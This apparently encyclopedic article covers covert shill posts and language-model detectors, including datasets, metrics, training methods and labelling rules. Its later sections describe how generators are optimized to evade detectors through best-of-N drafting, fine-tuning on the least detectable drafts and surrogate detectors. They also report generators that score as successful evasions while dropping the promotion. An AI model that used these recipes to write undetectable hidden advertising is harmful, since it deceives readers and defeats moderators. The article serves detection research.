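# Language models that write shill posts and the detectors trained against them

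## Shill posts, detectors and the contest between them

A shill post promotes a product, an asset or a cause while concealing the author's stake in it. In the older sense, a shill is an accomplice who poses as an eager customer in a crowd. Online shills post in forum threads and comment sections, and a language model can now write their posts. Some researchers study the problem by having one language model write shill posts and training a second to flag them, so that each improves in response to the other.

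A case from 2026 shows what such a detector would face. In late May the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental pharmacology, banned new standalone posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved the subject into weekly threads. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators told Koebler (2026) that companies selling these compounds had been planting posts for chatbots to pick up. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote. AEO, or answer engine optimization, is the practice of shaping the material that ChatGPT or Google's AI search draws on when it answers a question. Reddit licenses its content to both Google and OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026), so a planted recommendation can reach people who have never opened the forum.

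The moderators had trouble telling planted posts from sincere ones. Many of the accounts had ordinary-looking histories, and some belonged to real people whom brands had paid, according to TechSpot. One moderator called the work "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent users. Reddit has its own automated detection, which Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes as a fight against stealth marketing, but the moderators still closed off a whole topic.

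### Three separate questions

People tend to confuse three questions about a post: whether a machine wrote it, whether it is promotional, and whether it hides an interest. Four invented posts show how the answers can differ.

| Invented post | Machine-written? | Promotional? | Hides an interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runner raves about shoes she bought with her own money | No | Yes | No |
| An employee of a supplement firm types out a glowing "customer" story and leaves out the job | No | Yes | Yes |
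| A student has a chatbot tidy the grammar of a question about sleep | Yes | No | No |
| A company posts a chatbot-written launch notice under its own name, marked as an advertisement | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the employee's story is a shill post. A tool that detects machine-written text would miss it and flag what the student and the company wrote. One that detects sales language would flag the employee's story, but also what the runner and the company wrote. The runner and the employee could even have used the same words, because the difference is in who wrote them.

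The runner's post is a hard negative, an honest post that looks promotional. A shill post that looks honest is called a hard positive. Hard negatives are common. In *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote. Annotators found 612 covert advertisements among them, compared with 1,127 posts in which people simply talked about products they had used.

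Their definition of a covert advertisement requires that the author intend to promote a product or paid service for direct financial gain from the brand, and deliberately disguise the post as ordinary content. A labeled advertisement fails the second condition. "Shill post" is a broader term that also covers posts by someone who talks up a cryptocurrency they hold, or by a campaigner who poses as a neutral bystander, though no brand pays either of them. A forum's own rules may allow posts that fit both definitions. One r/Biohackers moderator told reporters that organic-seeming recommendations from brands were acceptable, a form of marketing that had always existed, but objected to the coordinated campaigns.

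The word "shilling" also has an older technical use in research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. There, a shilling attack means planting fake user profiles. In the setup described by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *SemanticShield*, the system learns from a table of which users interacted with which items, and the attacker adds fake users whose interactions push chosen items up the rankings. The attack doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing anything. Their detector looks for suspicious behaviour, such as two users with very similar histories or one who dwells on items hardly anyone else touches, and then has a language model judge whether the remaining histories make sense. It caught over 99% of the fake users on average on each of three datasets, and wrongly flagged under 1% of the real ones. Those figures don't measure how well a model can spot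 a shill post, though a reader who meets them under the heading "shilling detection" could easily assume they do. The two fields are starting to overlap, since some recommenders now use language models that read item descriptions. *GuardAgent* (2026) deals with promotional text aimed at those models, which is still meant to change a ranking rather than persuade a reader.

### One round of the contest

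The contest is between a generator and a detector. The generator, the attacker, is a language model that writes shill posts. The detector is a model that reads a post, a thread or an account's history and decides whether to flag it.

In each round, the generator writes a batch of posts, each of which must carry the payload, the promotional message that makes the post useful to an attacker. The detector then scores these posts, mixed in with honest ones, for suspicion. Posts that score low and keep their payload count as successes for the generator, and a training step makes it more likely to write that way again. The detector is also trained on the same batch, with the correct labels, so that it gives the successful posts higher scores next time. This process, in which the generator and detector learn in response to each other, is called co-evolution.

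The generator has to include a promotional message (the payload) in its posts, because otherwise it could win by writing posts that promote nothing. The detector's input also has to include honest posts, or it could win by flagging everything.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers first produce a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. In one version of the system that Li and colleagues built, a language model rates how genuine a user looks from 1 to 5, and the system flags anyone below 3. Changing the threshold to catch more fakes generally also flags more innocent users, so a single number can't fully describe a detector's performance.

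In *CHASM*, Zheng and colleagues gave fifteen models posts with a short criterion and asked for a yes or no on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model well behind today's, found the largest share of the covert advertisements, with a recall of 0.921 and a precision of 0.273. Applied to all 4,992 posts, those rates give roughly the following counts.

| | Covert advertisement | Any other post | Total |
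|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 564 | 1,502 | 2,066 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 2,878 | 2,926 |
| Total | 612 | 4,380 | 4,992 |

Recall is the share of shills that the detector flags, here 564 out of 612, or 92%. The miss rate, which papers written from the attacker's side call the evasion rate, is the share it fails to flag, here 8%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 564 out of 2,066, or 27%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest posts that the detector flags, here 1,502 out of 4,380, or 34%. Moderators who acted on these flags would have accused between two and three honest posters for every shill they caught, which is the outcome the r/Biohackers moderators feared.

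Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.42. A harmonic mean stays near the smaller of its two inputs, so a detector with poor precision gets a low F1 even if its recall is excellent.

The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random shill post above a random honest one, and guessing gives 0.5. It summarizes the ranking across all possible thresholds. A model that only answers yes or no produces many ties, and if each tie counts as half a win, the AUC is the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. The counts above give 0.79, in line with the 0.791 that Zheng and colleagues report. Even with that AUC, nearly three in four of the detector's flags are wrong.

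Precision also depends on how common shill posts are. They make up 12% of *CHASM*. If they made up 1% of a forum, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have precision below 3%.

### How the two models learn

Generators and detectors both usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller set of examples chosen for the task, which are correctly labelled posts for a detector and text to imitate for a generator. The gain can be large. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached an F1 of 0.421 on *CHASM* when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to classify posts without fine-tuning, and 0.756 after they fine-tuned it on part of the dataset. The best result without fine-tuning was 0.597, from the much larger GPT-4o.

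One weakness of imitation is that it gives a model examples to copy but none to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the replies people preferred from a set of pairs. The probability it gave to the rejected replies also rose, since good and bad replies to the same prompt have a lot in common.

Preference optimization deals with this by training on pairs, one text marked better and the other worse. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, the model learns to widen the gap between the probabilities of the two, measured against a frozen copy of itself that keeps it from drifting too far. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a simple loss function could do this without reinforcement learning. ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, dispenses with the frozen copy and with the separate round of fine-tuning that normally comes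 first. Its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus a weighted penalty, and the penalty shrinks as the odds of the better text grow relative to the odds of the worse one. (The odds of a text are its probability divided by one minus its probability.)

Reinforcement learning does not need pairs. The model writes something, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The same score may be good for one prompt and poor for another, so training needs a way to judge what counts as high. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward, then updates the model according to how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. It also clips each update so that one lucky sample cannot change the model too much.

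Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the predicting network. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it draws several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a detector gives four verdicts on one honest post, three right and one wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. Each right verdict gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73, so the update pushes hardest against the mistake. If all four verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the detector learns nothing from the example. Li and colleagues trained their detector with GRPO and made the penalty for missing a fake user larger than the penalty for accusing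 a real one. This is a policy choice, and a forum worried about over-moderation might well want the reverse.

DPO and ORPO usually learn from pairs of posts collected in advance, while reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO learn from what the model is writing now. For someone building a contest, this is the main practical difference between them. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better in comparisons, but that many developers still prefer DPO-style methods because they are simpler, and that the data often matter far more than the algorithm. A contest probably strengthens the case for reinforcement learning somewhat, since two posts ranked correctly against last week's detector may be in the wrong order for this week's.

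An attacker can also use best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes N texts and the attacker keeps the one the detector scores as least suspicious. This requires no training of the generator, so it is a simple baseline for any trained attacker to beat.

### From spam filters to language models

Treating detection as a game predates language models. Spam researchers described their work this way in the early 2000s, because senders reworded their messages whenever a filter improved. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The aim was a good generator, and the second network served mostly to train it.

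Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, trained a generator and a detector against each other to improve the detector rather than the generator. They used Reddit conversations and built both models on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In each turn they trained the generator by reinforcement learning until the detector's accuracy fell below a set level, then retrained the detector until its accuracy recovered. Early on, the generator fooled the detector with garbled mock-biblical English, which the detector had never seen. After about 30 turns the detector's accuracy stayed above 0.75. Against the generator's hardest attack it scored 0.853, while a detector trained once on a fixed dataset scored 0.518. The gain was smaller on randomly sampled replies from GPT-3, a model that took no part in the training, with scores of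 0.626 and 0.460. The task was only to tell human replies from machine ones, which is the first of the three questions.

*Adversarial Botometer* (2024) modelled a similar contest between a conversational bot and a bot detector. A 2025 shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same problem, brought promotion into this contest. In *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025), Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues entered both a language model that worked covert advertisements into chatbot answers and classifiers to detect them.

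Meanwhile, language models had changed the attacker's costs. A spammer who paid people to write had good reason to reuse text, which made the posts easy to catch. A language model can word every copy differently and tailor each one to a different audience, in another language if needed. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred works, describes attacks that keep a deceptive meaning intact while changing the style and surface cues that detectors rely on. The survey covers false or misleading claims, but a shill post may contain nothing false for a fact-checker to find. PPC Land quotes one marketing firm that offers clients "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts".

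Language models also help the people who build detectors. The people who write real shill posts seldom admit it, so those posts are hard to label, whereas anyone who runs a generator knows which posts it wrote and can label as many as the detector needs. But if every shill post in the training set comes from a machine and every honest post from a person, the detector can score well by recognizing machine writing. It would then flag an honest post if a student had used a chatbot to fix the grammar, and it would miss a sales pitch that an employee had typed by hand.

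## Deciding what to flag and finding reliable labels

Training a detector requires posts labeled as shill or honest, but the hidden interest that separates them usually leaves no trace in the text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gives an example in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). A dog owner posts that a new, more expensive brand of dog food has made their dog's fur softer and shinier and is worth the extra money. If the owner bought the food, the post is an ordinary customer's opinion. The same is true if the food came free with a coupon that a store gave to every buyer of the maker's older brand, and nobody asked for a review. But if the owner belongs to a program whose members get free products and agree to review them, the post is an endorsement, and the owner has a connection to disclose.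 The wording could be identical in all three cases, and a detector that reads only the post would then mislabel at least one of them.

### The legal test

*Disclosure of material connections* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires clear disclosure of an endorser's connection to the seller if the connection "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and the audience would not reasonably expect it. Lawyers call such a connection "material".

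Besides money, the connections that FTC staff list in their published answers to common questions include friendship, family ties, employment, and an agreement between two authors to review each other's books. The test is how readers would see the connection, so a knife reviewer who is sure that free knives don't sway their judgement should still mention them. So should a paid reviewer who lists a product's faults along with its merits, and a brand's paid endorser who criticizes a competitor. The disclosure also has to be where readers will see it, not in the comments section or on the author's profile page.

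*CHASM*, the dataset of RedNote posts, uses a narrower definition that counts only direct financial gain from the brand. If a restaurant owner's brother praises the food without disclosing the relationship, his post fails the FTC's test but doesn't meet *CHASM*'s definition. The FTC has no jurisdiction over political advertisements, so its test leaves out shill posts for a political cause.

The Guides interpret the law but do not have the force of law. A separate rule, in effect since October 2024, allows courts to impose civil penalties for knowing violations. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), it bars businesses from creating, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who do not exist, "such as AI-generated fake reviews", or by people who never used the product. The rule prohibits this misrepresentation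 whether a person or a model wrote the review. FTC staff explain that it has no blanket ban on AI-generated avatars in marketing, and that its disclosure requirements cover only company insiders. They add that a paid influencer who doesn't disclose the payment may instead break the older FTC Act. Fake reviews are therefore a poor substitute for a collection of shill posts, because a real customer can hide a payment and still describe the product truthfully.

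### Labels from human readers

The obvious way to get labels is to have people read posts and judge them. Zheng and colleagues did this for *CHASM*, more carefully than most projects can afford to. They collected public posts in September and October 2024 through new accounts, so that browsing history wouldn't affect which posts the platform showed them, and removed any tagged as sponsored. Five students, all native Chinese speakers who used RedNote for more than an hour a day, then labelled the rest using a written guide. The guide counts purchase links and invitations to message privately as evidence of an advertisement. Sellers sometimes hide these in images or comments. Exaggerated praise and a focus on a single brand also count as evidence.

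The students first had to score at least 95% on 20 test questions whose answers the researchers had agreed on through discussion. The researchers hid another 50 such questions in the real work. For each post, one annotator decided whether it was about a product or service. Posts that were not were labelled honest, and the rest went to three annotators, who decided the label by majority vote. This procedure was 94% accurate on the hidden questions, compared with 78% for a single annotator, and took 43% of the labour of having three people read every post.

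Before the voting, the annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.65. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Their agreement was therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to unanimity, which is moderate for people with a shared guide.

These checks measure how well the annotators applied the guide, but they don't establish who was paid. Annotators would probably have labelled a covert advertisement honest if it had no link, no gushing and some mention of rival brands, and a detector that caught it would then be marked wrong. Even a low rate of such errors matters because honest posts are so much more common. If 2% of the 4,380 posts labelled honest were really covert advertisements, about 88 posts, a perfect detector would appear to have a precision of 87%.

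The fifteen models that Zheng and colleagues tested are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text. The zero-shot prompt contained the post and a short criterion, and the in-context prompt added an example of each label. The researchers also fine-tuned two small models in five rounds, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth. The table gives the F1 scores.

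| Model | Zero-shot | In-context | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.521 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.571 | 0.592 | |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.568 | 0.576 | |
| Step-R1-V-Mini | 0.566 | 0.550 | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.511 | 0.453 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.506 | 0.436 | |
| GLM-4-Flash | 0.445 | 0.284 | |
| QvQ-Max | 0.440 | 0.378 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.422 | 0.403 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.422 | 0.531 | |
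| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.421 | 0.434 | 0.756 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.403 | 0.316 | 0.590 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.354 | 0.182 | |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.272 | 0.000 | |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.242 | 0.241 | |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Adding examples to the prompt helped only four of the fifteen models, and it made DeepSeek-VL2 stop flagging covert advertisements altogether. Fine-tuning helped both models it was tried on, mainly by reducing false alarms. The reported rates imply that the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged about 120 of the 4,380 honest posts, compared with about 590 for GPT-4o. But it missed 27% of the covert advertisements, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. A moderator would therefore find the two models very different to work with, even though their AUCs are almost identical, at 0.852 and 0.851.

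The zero-shot models may have struggled partly because the criterion was whether a post contained persuasive content that encouraged shopping. This is a test for promotion, and many honest posts would meet it. A longer prompt that spelled out the annotators' criteria didn't fix the problem. It raised GPT-4o's precision only from 0.464 to 0.482 and lowered its recall from 0.836 to 0.672.

To test how much images and comments mattered, the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B without each in turn, and both versions did significantly worse. Even when the fine-tuned model had the full post, 12 of the 34 errors they analysed came from missing a clue in the comments, such as a shopping link. A post can look innocent until the seller replies to a question underneath it. Zheng and colleagues argue that a post's label can change as comments are added, and they recommend that platforms also use account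 histories and user reports, neither of which *CHASM* contains. If a generator writes only the body of a post, its detector isn't trained on this kind of evidence.

### Labels from takedowns, slips and prices

Other labels come from events outside the post. Some platforms publish archives of accounts they have removed for covert campaigns. These archives show behaviour from real operations, but only those the platform caught. A detector trained on them learns to find the kinds of shills the platform already caught, and any shill the platform missed may be labelled as an honest user in the training data. The archives also label whole accounts rather than individual posts. An account that ran a campaign may have posted about football for a year first, and if every post inherits the account's label, the football posts are mislabelled as shilling.

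*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes Fox8-23, a Twitter dataset whose builders identified accounts run by language models through the accounts' own self-revealing messages. Such labels are fairly trustworthy when positive, but they over-represent careless operators. They also show only whether a machine wrote the text, not what it was promoting or for whom.

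In cryptocurrency markets, a price jump after a post can also serve as a label. But it measures influence, and a sincere enthusiast with a large following may have more influence than a shill nobody believes. News that breaks at the same time can also move the price by itself.

### Writing the promotions yourself

The remaining source of labels is promotions that the researcher inserts or has a generator write. A contest between two models relies on this source. The labels are certain, but the detector may learn to recognize machine writing instead of hidden promotion.

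Suppose there are 100 each of human-written promotions, machine-written promotions, honest human posts and honest machine posts, and every promotion hides its author's stake. If a builder trains a detector only on the machine-written promotions and the honest human posts, it learns to flag anything a machine wrote.

| Cell | In the training data? | Posts flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
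| Machine, promotional | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Human, honest | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Machine, honest | No | 100 | 0 |
| Human, promotional | No | 0 | 0 |

The detector scores 100% on new posts from the first two cells, which were in its training set, and 0% on posts from the two cells that were not. Its accuracy across all four is 50%, no better than chance. A test set built the same way as the training set would not reveal this failure.

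Research on fake news has found a milder form of the problem. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same four cells, with real and fake news in place of honest and promotional posts. Detectors trained only on human-written articles still detected machine-written fakes, but those trained only on machine-written fakes did worse on human-written ones. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), detectors were nearly perfect on fakes written by language models and much weaker on human-written ones. The researchers suspect that the detectors relied on shortcuts in the machine text.

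Cleaning up generated text doesn't remove every difference from real messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, matched the length of the original messages, and removed giveaways such as long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the user habitually used them. Links were still far less common in the imitations (0.6%) than in the real messages (4.2%). A detector trained on such text could learn to treat a link as a sign of honesty, but in the guide for *CHASM*, a purchase link counts as a sign of dishonesty.

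A better remedy is to have a machine write the honest posts as well. If both classes are machine-written, machine authorship doesn't predict the label, and the detector has to rely on other features. This is why ordinary chatbot answers make better negatives than human text when the positives come from a chatbot. But adding only the machine-honest cell to the two in the example would still let a detector score 100% in training by flagging posts that are both machine-written and promotional. It would score 75% on all four cells because it would miss every human shill. The training data, or at least the test set, needs some human shills too.

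In the Webis Generated Native Ads 2024 dataset, both the answers with advertisements and those without are machine-written. A native advertisement is one made to look like the content around it, here a chatbot's answer. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues describe how they built the dataset in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024). They submitted 4,868 search queries from ten commercial fields, such as banking and vacations, twice each to Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, and kept 11,303 English answers of four to twelve sentences. For each field they compiled 100 products or brands, with the qualities an advertiser might want to stress. GPT-4 suggested items that suited a query, the researchers picked two, and GPT-4 worked one into a copy of an answer. They discarded copies in which GPT-4 had altered more than one sentence, which left 6,041 answers with an advertisement.

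Each of these is nearly the same as its original, so a detector can't rely much on topic or length to tell them apart. The researchers also put all advertisements for the same item in the same part of the data (training, validation or test), so a detector can't pass the test by memorizing brand names from its training examples.

The insertion still left traces, because GPT-4 fell back on stock phrases when it found no natural link between the product and the answer. "For those who" introduced 399 of the advertisements, about one in fifteen, and "alternatively" introduced another 54. A subtler risk is that a detector could learn to recognize a sentence by GPT-4 in an answer by Copilot instead of the advertisement, since GPT-4 rewrote a sentence in every positive and in no negative. One could guard against this by having GPT-4 also reword a sentence in each negative without adding a product.

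Answers labeled "no advertisement" can still read like advertising. Schmidt and colleagues showed three people 50 answers that GPT-4, used as a detector, had flagged even though no advertisement had been inserted. In 26 cases, the majority agreed with GPT-4. Copilot and YouChat had sometimes picked up the language of the company websites they drew on. The label correctly records what the researchers did, but the annotators were also right about how the text reads. A builder therefore has to choose whether the detector should learn to recognize inserted advertisements or any text that reads like advertising. Schmidt and colleagues regard such flags as correct for an ad blocker, but for a detector of hidden interests the same flags would be false alarms unless someone had paid for the wording.

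The larger 2025 version has 30,731 answers without advertisements and 13,996 with them. It draws on four search engines, several models inserted the advertisements, and the products come from real sponsored search results. Using several models should reduce the quirks that all the positives share. But Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* that the prompts specified where an advertisement should go and how to phrase it, for instance as a follow-up question, but not its style of persuasion. They sort styles by whether the promotion is overt or covert, and whether it appeals to reason or emotion. An advertisement that mentions a product as one option among several shares little vocabulary with one that evokes nostalgia. A dataset that covers only some styles can therefore misrepresent the advertisements a detector will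 encounter, even if every label is correct.

### Hard examples

A detector can score well because its test data is easy. Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, found that a simple classifier reached about 98% accuracy on held-out Webis data, and took this as a sign that the inserted advertisements shared obvious patterns. They then had GPT-4o write harder examples based on Wikipedia articles about real products. The hard positives were indirect or implicit advertisements, and the hard negatives were factual descriptions with no promotional intent.

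These negatives teach a detector that a post can name a product without advertising it. They are hard in a different way from the enthusiastic customer posts that trouble forum moderators. If every honest example is neutral in tone, the detector may learn to treat enthusiasm as a sign of shilling and wrongly flag a runner who loves her shoes. It therefore needs honest posts that are very enthusiastic too. The product-sharing posts in *CHASM* are better examples because they come from real customers. The matching hard positives are undisclosed promotions with a casual tone, some criticism and a mention of competitors.

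### A rule for borderline cases

An annotation rule works best as a short series of questions that different people would answer the same way. Does the post promote something, including by criticizing a rival? Is there evidence that the author has a stake in it? Would readers of this forum already know about that stake, or does the post disclose it where they can't miss it? A post counts as shilling if the answers are yes, yes and no. The table applies these questions to some awkward cases, most adapted from the FTC's examples.

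| Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer raves about something they bought | Honest | No connection to the seller |
| A customer praises a free sample that the store gave everyone | Honest | Nobody asked for the post |
| A member of a free-product review scheme doesn't mention the scheme | Shill | The agreement is a hidden connection |
| A paid reviewer gives pros and cons but leaves out the payment | Shill | Balance does not remove the stake |
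| A post opens with "Paid ad" | Disclosed advertisement | Readers can see the connection |
| An employee praises the firm's product and names the employer only on a profile page | Shill | Readers may never open the profile |
| A cryptocurrency's holder urges others to buy and conceals the holding | Shill | The stake is hidden, though no seller paid |

Disclosed advertisements should have their own label. Labeling them "honest" usefully trains the detector on heavy sales language in both classes, but moderators of a forum that bans all advertising will want to find them later. Annotators also need to see what readers see, including images, comments and any disclosure tag. If the tag is missing from the text they receive, they will mark an honest sponsor as a shill.

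For most real posts, nothing shows whether the author has a stake, so annotators should have a "cannot tell" option. *CHASM*'s annotation screen offered three options: unrelated to a product, related but not an advertisement, and covert advertisement. An annotator who suspected a post but had no evidence still had to pick one. With a "cannot tell" option, the builder can leave such posts out of training and report how many there were. Anyone judging the detector would need that number, since leaving out the doubtful posts also makes the test easier.

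## Setting up a language model as the attacker

Every post the generator writes enters the training set labeled as a shill post, but that label is correct only if the post promotes something. If it doesn't, the detector learns to flag harmless text. So rewarding the generator only for avoiding detection isn't enough.

### The attacker's objective

Call the thread or question that the generator responds to *x*, the payload *a* and the finished post *y*. The detector gives the post a score *D*(*y*) from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspicious. The attacker's problem is to

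minimize the average *D*(*y*), subject to *P*(*y*, *a*) = 1, *F*(*y*) ≥ *f* and *R*(*y*, *x*) ≥ *r*.

*P* is 1 if the post still carries the payload and 0 if it doesn't. *F* and *R* measure fluency and relevance, and *f* and *r* are the lowest values the builder accepts. These minimums exclude posts that fool the detector but would be useless on a real forum, such as the garbled English that worked for a while in the Reddit experiment by Gao and colleagues.

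The payload condition matters most, because without it a detector can look much worse than it is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of promotional posts and 5% of honest ones. Against a generator that always promotes, its miss rate is 10%. If the generator drops the promotion from half its posts, the detector flags only 47.5% of the total, and its miss rate appears to rise to 52.5%, even though it still catches 90% of the posts that promote something.

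Adding a bonus for the payload may not fix this. If the reward is one minus the detector's score, plus 0.5 for promotion, a promotional post that scores 0.9 earns 0.6, while a harmless one that scores 0.05 earns 0.95. Training would favour the harmless post unless the bonus exceeded 0.85. It is safer to give every post without the payload a reward of zero, however low its score.

Payload failures occurred in 2025 at Touché, a yearly academic competition on systems that analyse and generate arguments. In one task, teams built systems that answered a search query from a set of web passages. When the organizers also supplied a product and a list of its qualities, the system had to include an advertisement for it in the answer. The organizers ranked submissions by the miss rate of a classifier they kept hidden, with no payload condition. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues,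 2025) reports that they also read up to 100 responses per submission by hand and found 20 in which the generator had attached the product's qualities to something else. This happened only with generic products such as "health insurance plan", and the classifier marked these responses as free of advertising. The miss rates and the sampling rule imply that the organizers read about 165 misses in all, so roughly one in eight was a failed promotion that counted as a successful evasion.

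A check that only looks for the product's name could pass a botched promotion, so a better one also tests whether the claims are about the right product and whether a reader would think better of the product afterward. A language model can check every post this way, but the builder should still read a sample, because a generator trained against an automatic check can learn to exploit its mistakes.

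It also helps to rate each quality separately. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compare two versions of an answer that contains an advertisement. They say which version flows better, which keeps the rest of the answer more useful, which advertisement is easier to notice, and which they would be more likely to click. With separate ratings, a builder can tell an advertisement that blends in from one that is too subtle to sell anything.

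### Ways to drive a generator

The main methods differ in how much the attacker needs to learn from a detector, and when.

| Method | What the attacker needs from a detector | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | One draft per post |
| Best-of-N | A score for every draft, for as long as the attack runs | N drafts and N scores per post |
| Fine-tuning on the least detectable drafts | Scores while building the training set | Several drafts per example, then a training run |
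| Preference optimization | A ranking of drafts while building the pairs | Several drafts per pair, then a training run |
| Reinforcement learning | A new score for every draft throughout training | Repeated drafting, scoring and updating |

With prompting, the attacker changes the instructions without knowing whether the new output will evade detection. Heineking and colleagues simulated this in their study of advertising styles by changing the style of the advertisements, the model that wrote them, or both, without using a detector to guide the changes. This gave them nine new versions of a test set, each with 1,904 advertisements.

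With best-of-N, the attacker has to generate several drafts for every post. Fine-tuning requires computation beforehand, but the attacker then needs only one draft per post. Kim and colleagues, who entered Touché as TeamCMU from Carnegie Mellon University, used eight data-centre graphics processors to fine-tune a generator with 7 billion parameters, but only one to train one of their detectors. They said they also tried best-of-N because fine-tuning requires so much computation.

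Even a detector that returns only a yes or no helps the attacker, who can keep redrafting until a draft passes. A third team at Touché, Git Gud, did this with its own classifier. A numerical score helps more, because it also ranks the drafts that pass and shows which failed drafts came close.

None of the three teams that submitted generators used reinforcement learning. It is also the most demanding method for the builder, because the payload check has to run on every draft during training, and the generator can learn to exploit any gap in the check.

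Often the attacker can't query the real detector. It can instead train a surrogate detector on whatever data are available and optimize against that. This works only to the extent that the two detectors make the same mistakes. A miss rate therefore means little unless readers know whether the attacker had scores from the detector under test or from a surrogate. TeamCMU's experiments include both situations.

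### TeamCMU's classifiers and rewriters

Kim and colleagues built an attacker in which one copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote an ordinary answer and a rewriter added the advertisement. Their detectors were six versions of a classifier built on DeBERTa, a small Microsoft model for analysing text. Each version took the query and the answer as input and estimated the probability that the answer contained an advertisement.

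V0.0 learned only from the 2024 Webis dataset. For V0.1, five language models inserted advertisements for products they chose or made up, all with the same prompt. V0.2 used the same five models with twelve prompts that covered different sales styles. V0.3 added the hard positives and hard negatives about real products from Wikipedia. V0.4 used the same data in a curriculum ordered by difficulty, which was measured using V0.1's outputs. V0.5 also repeated the real-product examples until they balanced the made-up ones.

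The team then wrote new advertisements with three rewriters:

- The zero-shot rewriter worked from a prompt alone.
- For the fine-tuned rewriter, the team generated five candidates per example, kept the one that V0.4 found least likely to be an advertisement, and trained a model to imitate it.
- The best-of-10 rewriter used the zero-shot prompt to write ten drafts and kept the one with the lowest V0.4 score.

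The table gives the percentage of each rewriter's advertisements that each classifier caught. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, was 1.0.

| Classifier | What changed in training | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0.0 | Webis data only | 34.93 | 18.87 | 32.24 |
| V0.1 | Model-chosen products, one prompt | 86.77 | 66.16 | 54.35 |
| V0.2 | Model-chosen products, twelve prompts | 73.98 | 51.73 | 41.90 |
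| V0.3 | Hard examples about real products | 85.31 | 61.32 | 52.34 |
| V0.4 | Curriculum | 91.85 | 61.94 | 49.78 |
| V0.5 | Curriculum and balanced data | 69.36 | 49.79 | 46.93 |

V0.0 was 98% accurate on held-out Webis data but caught only 35% of the zero-shot rewriter's advertisements, even though that rewriter had no help from any detector. V0.0 had apparently learned to recognize how GPT-4 inserted advertisements into the Webis answers, and using a different model with a different prompt was enough to evade it.

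The later versions did much better, although going from one prompt to twelve made the classifier worse, and so did balancing the data. The curriculum gained about six and a half points against the zero-shot rewriter. One training run per version is weak evidence for ranking the recipes, but all five versions with synthetic data caught at least about twice as many zero-shot advertisements as V0.0.

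V0.4 was the best detector against the zero-shot rewriter, so the team used it to guide the other two rewriters. But V0.1 caught more of those two rewriters' advertisements than V0.4 did. The difference grew at a temperature of 0.5, where V0.1 caught 55.22% of the fine-tuned rewriter's advertisements and V0.4 caught 46.24%. V0.1 probably did better because both rewriters were optimized to exploit V0.4's weaknesses, only some of which V0.1 shared. A builder who ranks detectors on unoptimized text may therefore pick one that is no longer the best once an attacker optimizes against it.

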